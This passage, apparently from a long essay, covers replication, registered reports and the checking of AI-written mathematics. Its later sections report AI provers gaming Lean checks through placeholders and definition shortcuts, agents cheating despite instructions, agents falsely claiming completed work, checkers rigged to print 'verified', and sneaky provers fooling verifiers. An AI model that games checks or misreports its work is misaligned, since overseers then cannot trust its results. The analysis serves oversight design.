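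Pooling an original study with its replication looks like a lenient test because the original studies are not a fair sample. Journals mostly publish significant results, and a small study of a weak effect usually has to overestimate the effect to reach significance. Pooling carries this exaggeration into the combined result. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data with methods that try to correct for this bias. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the original studies, but between 59% and 81% of the pairs still showed some effect. Many findings that "failed" to replicate may therefore be real but much weaker than first reported.

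A yes-or-no criterion can also exaggerate the difference between similar results. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), Colin Camerer described three of the seven failed economics replications as near misses and the other four as clear failures.

### What a failed replication shows

Suppose a published finding has a 64% chance of being true, and a replication has 90% power. If the effect does not exist, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of coming out significant in the original direction. A successful replication then raises the chance that the finding is true to about 98%, and a failed one lowers it to about 15%.

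But teams usually calculate power from the effect size in the original paper, and effects in the replications were often about half that size. If the true effect is half as large, a replication designed for 90% power has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. A failure then lowers the probability that the finding is true only from 64% to 54%. To deal with this, the teams that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science* used samples about five times as large as the originals.

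The same uncertainty affects estimates of how many published findings are true. If the psychology replications really had 92% power, a 36% success rate would mean that about 37% of the original findings were true. If their real power was 60%, the figure would be about 58%. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* similarly uses the replication rate to estimate both the power of psychology studies and the chance that their findings are true.

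In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that 67% of the findings they tested were true and that the true effects were on average 71% of their published size. If false findings count as zero, the average effect should be about 48% of its published size, which is close to what they observed. So false findings and exaggerated true ones both seem to have contributed to the drop in effect size.

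A replication can also fail because it was not the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American experiment that used Barack Obama, then the president, to test an idea about political behaviour. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original idea was about Obama, presidents or leaders in general. If the result is different, the original authors can say the new team chose wrongly, and sometimes they will be right. But if they explain every failed replication this way, they are defending a much narrower claim than the one in their paper.

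A successful replication does not prove that the original explanation was correct. If people who nap also sit in a quieter room than people who stay awake, the nappers may do better on a memory test every time someone repeats the study, even if the naps have no effect. Rechecking a proof with a kernel does not have this problem, because nothing outside the proof could cause it to pass.

### The cost of finding out late

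Replication usually comes years after people have begun to use a result. The psychology project published its results seven years after the original papers. The cancer project took at least nine years, and SCORE's results appeared eight to seventeen years after the papers it tested.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations to papers tested in the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

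The 153 citations are an uncertain measure of harm, because a few famous papers can raise an average a lot and scientists often cite a paper without relying on it. The 12% is more worrying because it suggests that most later authors either did not know about the failed replication or did not think it worth mentioning. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. That would explain why some of these papers got published and why so many people cited them.

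Suppose 20 papers a year cite a false finding, and a replication exposes it after seven years. By then 140 papers have cited it, and some of the researchers who wrote them may have designed experiments around it. The replication can stop others from doing the same if they hear about it, but it can't recover any time already spent on those experiments.

In medicine, some of this harm can fall on patients. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine that decides which treatments should go forward, including into trials on people. The cancer project suggests that many treatments are recommended because of results that do not hold up. Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody knows how often laboratory research also stops treatments that would have worked, which is a question about the completeness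 of the check. Replication projects provide little evidence on this because they concentrate on positive results. A laboratory that required perfect replication before every trial might protect some patients from useless drugs but deny others a useful one.

### How a registered report works

Replication checks a finding after publication. A registered report moves part of the check to before the experiment, when referees can still change the design. Someone planning the nap study as a registered report would go through five steps.

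1. The authors submit their question, hypothesis and methods before they collect any data. They name one memory test, the number of participants, the rule for excluding anyone and the analysis they will use.
2. Referees review the plan, which journals call stage 1. They might ask for more participants, or for both groups to sit in equally quiet rooms.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal accepts the paper *in principle*. It promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the authors carry out the plan properly.
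4. The authors collect the data and run the analysis they promised.
5. At stage 2, referees compare the finished paper with the plan and check that the conclusions follow from the results. They can reject it if the authors departed from the plan without good reason, but not because naps turned out to do nothing. The authors may add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

The cancer project worked much like this, with the journal *eLife* reviewing and publishing the plan for each replication in advance, as *The challenges of replication* (2017) explains. Many researchers who don't use registered reports *preregister* their studies by posting a plan online. That is easier, but usually nobody reviews the plan, and a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull.

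A registered report should keep *e* in the formula close to 5%, because the authors cannot pick the best of five memory tests after seeing the results. Referees can raise the power by asking for a larger sample. The format cannot make a hypothesis more likely to be true, but it lets readers see the hypotheses that failed. With 10% of hypotheses true and 80% power, 875 of every 1,000 tests would find nothing significant, and an ordinary journal might publish hardly any of them.

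Fraud is still possible because the referees at stage 2 see only a report. An author could invent data that fit the plan, or run the experiment first and then pretend to be planning it.

### Do registered reports make a difference?

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

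Authors chose which format to use, so this is not an experiment. Some may have chosen registered reports for risky ideas because they wanted guaranteed publication. More than half of the registered reports were also replications, and people may be more likely to repeat findings they doubt. But even among the rest, the data supported only about half of the first hypotheses.

The 96% would be suspicious even without a comparison. If a field tested only true hypotheses and its studies had 80% power, 80% of its results would be positive. To reach 96%, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study would need extremely high power. It is much more likely that authors and journals leave out many negative results, or that authors choose their hypotheses and analyses after seeing the data.

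The 44% also allows a rough estimate of how many of psychologists' hypotheses are true. If the registered reports had 90% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 46% of the hypotheses were true and about 94% of the positive results were correct. These figures depend on the assumed power and on which studies people chose to register, but they are much more encouraging than the 10% and 64% in the earlier example.

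Courtney Soderberg and colleagues tried to measure quality more directly in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (2021). They asked 353 researchers to rate papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 similar standard papers. The registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. On a scale from −4 to 4, the gap was about one point for the rigour of the methods, but for novelty and creativity it was small enough to be chance. The study therefore gives little support to the common worry that registered reports lead to boring research. However, the raters judged the papers without repeating the studies, and they may have recognised the format. Repeating a random sample of findings from both kinds of paper would be a better test.

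In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published what seemed to be stronger evidence that careful methods make findings more reliable. They reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then repeated each other's work, with a success rate of 86%. They credited practices such as large samples and preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors said that the authors had chosen some measures and analyses after seeing data, and had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although they wrote in the paper that they had. Critics had compared the paper with the project's earlier plans, which were to investigate a different question, whether effects shrink as people keep repeating a study. The authors accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other criticisms.

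The retraction removes one piece of evidence that large samples and preregistration produce very high replication rates, though it does not show that they are useless. It also shows why someone has to compare the plan with the finished paper. Several of the authors were leading advocates of preregistration, yet their paper passed ordinary refereeing with a false statement about its own preregistration. A referee at stage 2 of a registered report would have had the plan to check the paper against.

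### Fixing the test for an AI system

A developer can turn a failed safety test into a pass the same way the nap researcher finds an effect. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer tries twenty versions of the test and reports the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 64%, assuming the versions are independent. AI agents that write research papers can try far more than twenty analyses in one night. The developer and an outside evaluator should therefore agree on the test, the number of runs and the passing score before anyone sees a result. Lean users do something similar when they fix a formal statement before anyone tries to prove it.

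Scientists can safely disclose the test in a registered report because doing so does not change what they are measuring, such as how well people remember. An AI developer who knows the exact questions, however, can train a system to answer them. The evaluator therefore has to fix the test without revealing it, for example by leaving a sealed copy with a third party. Anyone can then confirm afterwards that the evaluator did not change the questions to suit the result.

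Outsiders should still repeat important tests after a system's release, since they may find something that everyone else missed. But their results will come too late for people who have already relied on the system. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can keep running their copies even after a repeated test fails. Late tests can only limit harm that a check before release could have prevented, and only if people hear about the failure and change what they do.

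## What happens when proofs arrive faster than people can read them

Replications often come late because few scientists have the time and money to run them. Mathematics has a similar shortage of referees, and AI systems now produce proofs much faster than referees can read them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors may also have become more open about using AI, so the real increase in use could be smaller.

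Checking a proof is normally much less work than finding one, but for machine-written proofs it can now cost more. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of ten research-level proofs at about $2,000, or $200 each. If journals paid referees $100 an hour, a ten-hour check of one proof would cost $1,000. (The $2,000 seems to leave out the cost of training the model and its attempts at problems it failed to solve.)

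### A fixed pool of referees

Suppose the journals in one subject rely on 50 referees, who each give 40 hours a year. Each paper takes ten hours to referee, so they can read 200 papers a year, and 200 arrive. Of these, 160 are correct and 40 have a fatal error. If referees pass 95% of the correct papers and 40% of the wrong ones, the journals accept 152 correct papers and 16 wrong ones.

Now suppose submissions rise to 2,000, and only 30% of the 1,800 extra papers are correct. That is close to the 32% that graders found among the screened AI solutions to Erdős problems. The share of all submissions that are correct falls from 80% to 35%. If the referees read papers in order of arrival, the queue grows by 1,800 a year, so after one year a new paper would have to wait nine years. The journals could instead give up some care or some papers:

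| What the journals do | Correct papers accepted | Wrong papers accepted | Chance that an accepted paper is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 152 | 16 | 90% |
| Read a random 200 papers for ten hours each | 67 | 52 | 56% |
| Read all 2,000 for one hour each | 665 | 1,040 | 39% |
| Read only the 200 papers from the usual authors | 152 | 16 | 90% |

In the second row the referees are as careful as before, and a pass is weaker evidence that a paper is correct only because more submissions are wrong. The third row assumes that a hurried referee passes 80% of wrong papers. In the last row, which looks best, 540 correct papers go unread, and a newcomer with a good proof can't get it read. Journals could easily overlook this loss, because nobody learns that an unread paper was correct.

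A shortage of referees can also be much worse in one subject than another, because they can't easily switch fields. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) describe a system that searches papers for open problems and tries to solve them. They limited it to Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, because someone who knew the field had to check the results.

### Five releases from OpenAI

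Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI went from announcing ten solutions to publishing hundreds of manuscripts.

| Release | What OpenAI published | Who checked it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Posts claiming solutions to ten Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom, who runs the problem website | The solutions were already in the literature |
| May 2026 | A disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Nine outside mathematicians | The argument was correct |
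| August 2026 | Ten results, all with Lean proofs | Lean, specialists and a group of reviewers | No confirmed error in the main results, but missing citations |
| September 2026 | A Navier–Stokes proof with Lean files | Lean and outside critics | Disputes over credit and the formal statement |
| October 2026 | 722 manuscripts, some with Lean proofs | Lean for some, scattered readers for others | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within days |

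The first claim soon proved false. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, described the ten problems as previously unsolved. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but not a mathematical breakthrough. A kernel would not have caught the mistake, because it accepts correct proofs of known and new theorems alike.

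OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture got far more expert attention than an ordinary paper. Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nine mathematicians verified and explained the disproof. Days later, Anthropic announced that its model had independently found a slightly weaker one. By August, OpenAI could list five follow-up research papers.

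*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error remaining in any main result. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment each. One reviewer thought the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, was too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in some of the reviews they summarise, so their audit is only partly independent.

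They also had to withdraw one of their own objections. A formula in the chapter on quantum games had a bar over one symbol to indicate failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to be about success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one OpenAI published.

Later research can support a theorem without anyone rereading its proof. In one of its results, OpenAI claims, roughly, that it is hard to find a point in an *n*-dimensional lattice that is at most *n*^(1/400) times as far from a given target as the nearest lattice point is. A later paper by Song raises this factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's weaker conclusion follows even if OpenAI's proof is flawed.

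The Lean files from August specified version 4.32.0, which lacked two kernel fixes from late July, but anyone can recheck the files with a newer version. Missing citations were harder to deal with. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed in its first press release that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade.

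The dispute over credit grew much bigger in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort. Secrecy would also make checking harder, since fewer outsiders would know enough to judge the finished proof.

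Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved but says the proof still needs checking. Liu notes that critics dispute whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and that the result concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own proof for a fluid without such a force. When Liu wrote, they had not released its numerical part and nobody had checked it independently.

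### The 722 manuscripts

For the October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each manuscript took ten hours to referee, all of them would take 7,220 hours. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a statement criticising the Navier–Stokes release. An hour from each would be enough only if any of them could read any paper, and some papers may have only five qualified readers, who may already have other papers to referee.

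A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

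Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers as checked, which is 22% of the manuscripts but would be 44% of the 372 groups, so they and Infobae are probably counting different things. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones.

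Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker Liu helped develop, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven were not a random sample, but since every one of these prominent papers had a mistake, it is hard to believe that the less prominent ones have none.

### What is left after a kernel has checked everything

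Suppose the journals in the example required a Lean proof with every paper. If the formal statements were right, Lean's kernel would reject all 1,300 wrong papers and leave 700 correct ones. Referees would still have to judge whether each remaining paper matters, credits earlier work and is clear enough for others to follow. If that took five hours a paper instead of ten, they would need 3,500 hours but have only 2,000.

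*Significance* is a problem because a kernel also accepts dull theorems. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area, number theory, and considered only seven relevant.

AI systems can probably help with attribution. GPT-5's literature search in 2025 found papers that Bloom had missed, and a referee could use a similar search to look for earlier versions of a theorem. But a literature search cannot find unpublished ideas, so it would not have settled the dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge.

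The quality of exposition varied a lot in October. In *Information Age*, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee says one manuscript was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". A clear introduction would save every later reader time, which a Lean file may not do.

### Proposed changes and objections to them

The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, makes 23 recommendations. *Mathematics in the age of AI* quotes four of them. Authors should disclose their use of AI, make reviewing easier with precise references and formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and try to find and credit their sources. The fourth is that credit and responsibility should belong to humans.

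OpenAI disagrees about credit, arguing that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI, though it accepts responsibility for the August results being correct. Its argument about credit is reasonable, but a referee needs a person who can answer questions about the proof, and the October manuscripts named no human authors.

The declaration's main weakness is that nobody has to follow it. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study gave AI companies more specific recommendations in September, including publishing their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that the company omitted the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed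 to solve. That would help outsiders judge how often the model succeeds, much as registered reports let readers see the hypotheses that failed.

Requiring **formal proofs at submission** would remove most of the work of checking correctness. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced its Lean-verified manuscripts first. This is a fair demand of a company whose own model can write Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom already aims to publish journal papers that pair readable proofs with Lean proofs. But requiring Lean proofs from everyone would be hard on authors who can't afford the computing or whose subject Mathlib covers poorly. If journals required them only for machine-written proofs, authors would have a reason to hide their use of AI, which Tao wants to avoid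 "at all costs".

AI pre-screening could reject some bad papers before a referee sees them. OSVerify uses one agent to propose possible errors and another to decide which are real. Liu reports that, on 94 solutions to research problems, OSVerify's best version caught 62% of the wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. At those rates, a filter in the example would leave about 665 correct papers and 490 wrong ones. This would raise the share of correct papers from 35% to 58%, but the referees would still have 1,155 papers to read and time for only 200.

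The test used deliberately weak models, so a newer filter may do better. But running more filters may add little if they miss the same errors. In one case that Liu describes, three frontier AI systems found nothing wrong with a draft proof in twelve rounds of checks. OSVerify then found an error in it. Authors could also run a journal's filter themselves and keep revising until the paper passed, whether or not they had fixed the mathematics.

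**Making authors explain their results** would slow submissions. If every paper needed an author who had spent a week learning to defend it, one person could submit only about 50 a year. DeMillo and Lipton want companies to defend their results in person, and expect the risk of public embarrassment to make those companies more careful. But a correct result could stay unpublished because nobody had time to learn it, even if other mathematicians could have used it immediately. A journal could reasonably refuse such a paper, but a public repository might still accept it if it were clearly labelled.

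DeMillo and Lipton also object that OpenAI has reportedly chosen experts to review some manuscripts, which they call a "flagrant violation" of the ethics of peer review. That seems too harsh, since mathematics editors already let an author's friend check correctness, and Appel and Haken helped choose their referees. It would be enough for OpenAI to name the reviewers and publish their reports.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao argues that journals still need human referees because no filter can replace acceptance by other mathematicians. His argument is weaker for correctness, since mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis as proved before any referee had read the proof. It is much stronger for significance, because someone has to decide which of 700 correct papers deserve a week of a specialist's time.

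Tao also wants mathematicians to give more credit for refereeing and exposition, and less for being first to solve a problem. This might persuade more people to referee, but even if it doubled the number of referees in the example to 100, they could carefully read only a fifth of the submissions.

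## Provers that are trained or driven to pass the check

Doubling the number of referees helps only if wrong papers stay as easy to recognise as before. Refereeing developed around authors who mostly want to be right, submit a few papers a year and lose standing when they publish a mistake. Auditors expect less good faith from the companies they check, but a company still files only one set of accounts a year. An AI system can make thousands of attempts at the same claim, and its developers may have trained it by rewarding whatever a checker accepted.

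In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to do more of what scored well. If the score is a checker's verdict, the model learns to produce work that the checker accepts. This is not the same as learning to be right if the checker ever accepts anything wrong.

### What 300 attempts do to a 1% error rate

Suppose a referee has a 1% chance of accepting any given wrong proof of a false statement. If a prover submits 300 different such proofs and the referee's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that the referee accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

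Repeated attempts can badly mislead readers who see only the proof that passed. Suppose a statement starts out equally likely to be true or false, and the referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 1% of incorrect ones. If the first attempt passes, the statement is 99% likely to be true. Over 300 attempts, a false statement is almost as likely to pass as a true one, so a pass makes the statement barely more than 50% likely to be true, even though the referee is as careful as before. To keep the chance of passing a false statement at 1% over 300 attempts, the referee could accept only about one incorrect proof in 30,000.

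Attempts are often not independent. If the 300 proofs are rewordings of only ten different mistakes, and a referee who spots a mistake once will spot it every time, the chance that one gets through is about 10%. But a prover that learns from each rejection may have a better than 1% chance on its later attempts. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that learns from Lean in this way. It runs several provers that share no information, and each uses Lean's error message to revise its proof after a failed check. A prover could use a referee's reports in the same way, and would also learn from them what that referee tends to overlook.

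Retrying against Lean does no harm as long as the kernel is sound. A false statement has no valid proof, so it cannot pass however many attempts the prover makes. More attempts only make the prover more likely to find a real proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested a search method on 659 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. With one AI prover, the method solved 26 problems when allowed 32 attempts at each, and 36 when allowed 128. If the kernel has a bug, as Lean's did in the summer of 2026, a prover able to find the bug could get a false statement accepted.

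### Evidence of cheating on proof tasks

Vamshi and Yang also listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs from one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume whatever is missing. These proofs had passed a text check for the placeholder's name. With 128 attempts per problem, the axiom audit removed 19 proofs found by the search method and 8 found by ordinary sampling. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the 19 were out of 44. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method for the difference. "Cheating" may be too strong a word, since a model could learn to use the placeholder in training just because it worked.

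Cheating is harder to excuse in agents that were told not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents that instruction and ran them on 71 formal conjectures, and 14% of the agents cheated anyway. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe what is probably the same experiment, by Paglieri and colleagues, in which solutions to 34 of 71 Lean tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition. If so, a small minority of agents may have spoiled almost half of the tasks. The Next Web treats the cheating as a reason to ask for Lean proofs, but Lean cannot stop this kind of cheating, because a shortcut in a definition changes what the theorem means and does not appear in the list of axioms.

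A prover can also benefit from a faulty statement by accident. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports an audit of 100 formal statements of solved problems, which found 14 that did not match the original. Seven differed only slightly and were still at least as hard. Four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended, of which at most two had a trivial shortcut. Even a few shortcuts can account for a large share of the problems a system solves. Suppose two statements in a set of 100 open problems have shortcuts, and a system that tries all 100 finds both but can solve only two others without one. Half of its four solutions are then worthless.

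After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether another false proof will fool experts for longer. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. He or she argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and that developers have strong reasons to use it on formal proofs. The second, who writes and reviews tools for Lean, also expects AI systems to cheat and to find more bugs, but he is betting that Lean gives people too many ways to inspect a suspicious proof for a flaw to stay hidden that long. For example, anyone who wrote out the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code would get an error at once. He worries more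 about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof.

The bet cannot measure the worst outcome, because a false proof that nobody sees through would count as a win for the optimist.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a software project that assumes its AI agents may try to game the checks. The agents write all the code and proofs, but they may not edit the specification they are working from once reviewers have approved it. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count, so a separate agent reruns every check from a clean copy. This seems wise, because Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of scientific workflows in which three-quarters of the failed runs in one set-up ended with a message that the work was complete.

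Philipp planted faults to see whether the system would catch them. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the rules failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed. In an earlier version, someone could swap two commands in a checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered checker still passed verification because its own proof covered the check but not the line that reported the verdict. The enforcement tools run under the agents' computer account, so an agent could still disable them deliberately.

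### What a prover stands to lose

A mathematician who publishes a false theorem loses some standing, which is one reason editors and referees can leave the author mainly responsible for correctness. An AI system has no career to damage, and nobody can make it pay compensation.

An AI system's developer does have a reputation and money to lose. A company whose system gives bad tax advice might well have to pay damages, while mathematicians don't get sued over a faulty lemma, so legal liability could give some developers a stronger reason to be careful than most academic authors have. But one mistake matters much less to a company that releases 722 manuscripts at once than to a person who publishes two papers a year, so the company has less reason to check each one.

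A human author can restore some of the incentive. The Decoder reports that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow produced a complete research paper with eight prompts to an AI system. The system proved the main result, but its proof of a corollary assumed a statement that is an open problem. It corrected the proof after a hint. An author who expects to answer for a paper has a good reason to look for such mistakes before anyone else reads it.

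Developers can also train a model with a penalty for false proofs. Suppose the model earns one point for an accepted proof and loses points if a later audit finds that the proof was false. If the audit catches 5% of the false proofs that pass, the penalty has to be more than 19 points for those proofs to lose points on average (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). A university could not punish an author that heavily for one mistake, but a developer can set the penalty at any level. However, no penalty discourages mistakes that the audit never catches, and training may push the model towards those mistakes.

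### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

If AI systems write papers and other AI systems review them, both may miss the same error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains why a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. The nine models, from seven families, answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The calculation uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

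effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

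Human reviewers share errors too. In Kohli's three sets of questions, the comparable figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people were more independent than the models but far from fully so. The questions were often ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. When nine models agreed on a different answer, their interpretation may sometimes have been reasonable. Whether a step in a proof follows is less open to interpretation, so the correlation could be quite different for proofs.

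Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much, since Kohli's panel already included seven model families. Using a different method should help more, such as checking a proof with a kernel or rerunning an experiment's code. Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention that text hidden in a submission can manipulate an AI reviewer, and neither of these methods is vulnerable to that.

### Arguments fitted to the reader

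In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training rewards a model for convincing a checker. Using grade-school mathematics problems, they trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and a larger model to write solutions that the small one would accept. In its "helpful" role the larger model earned points for convincing solutions that were correct, and in its "sneaky" role for convincing ones that were wrong. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

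Lawyers and grant applicants also write for particular readers, and clear writing makes a correct argument easier to check. In the experiment, the helpful solutions did become easier to judge. But the researchers could limit the reward to correct solutions because they had the answers. A developer who trains a system on open research questions has no answer key and may have to reward whatever convinces the reviewers, which could produce either kind of prover.

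Training for clarity also left the helpful prover solving fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by separating training for correctness from training to make solutions easy to check. In mathematics, developers can often let a kernel check the proofs and treat clear writing as a separate task.

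A prover can be too skilled for its reviewers to check reliably, even if it is not trying to persuade anyone. Suppose a proof has a 90% chance of being correct. If reviewers who would catch 60% of fatal errors find none, that chance rises to about 96%. If the proof is so advanced that they would catch only 10%, it rises to about 91%, so readers learn almost nothing from the reviewers' failure to find an error.

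A more skilled prover may make fewer errors. Mathematicians give established authors the benefit of the doubt for this reason, and an AI system could earn similar trust in areas where people can check its record. But readers would then be relying on that record, which may be a poor guide to work on harder problems that nobody has been able to check. A journal could test its reviewers' reliability by planting errors in some AI-written proofs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

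### Research conclusions

Most research papers do not prove theorems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two completed papers that were not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a prediction model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

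The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Even if all the experiments were reproducible, the conclusion would not follow from them.

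Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had misrepresented their data to get a better score. The agents began with more impressive claims and dropped them when experiments contradicted them. So a prover may fail to support its conclusions even when it isn't trying to cheat.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A company might prefer a lenient auditor for the same reason. The stricter tool looks better in hindsight, but it judged only two papers, both bad, so nobody can tell whether it recognises good research or rejects everything.

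Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though developers have since released stronger models. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to a more favourable result for Google's ScientistTwo, which used the same Claude model for its coding and experiments. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers on a par with accepted conference papers. But its builders reported that result themselves, and a program could score its tasks, which makes it much easier to know when an idea has worked.

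Blind peer review would remove the reviewers' bias, but a developer could submit many weak papers and announce only the one that was accepted. Conference decisions are random enough for this to matter. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Developers who cite an acceptance should say how many papers they submitted.

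### Which institution fits which claim

A company deciding how to check an AI system's work can start with what the system is claiming.

| Claim | Best fit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
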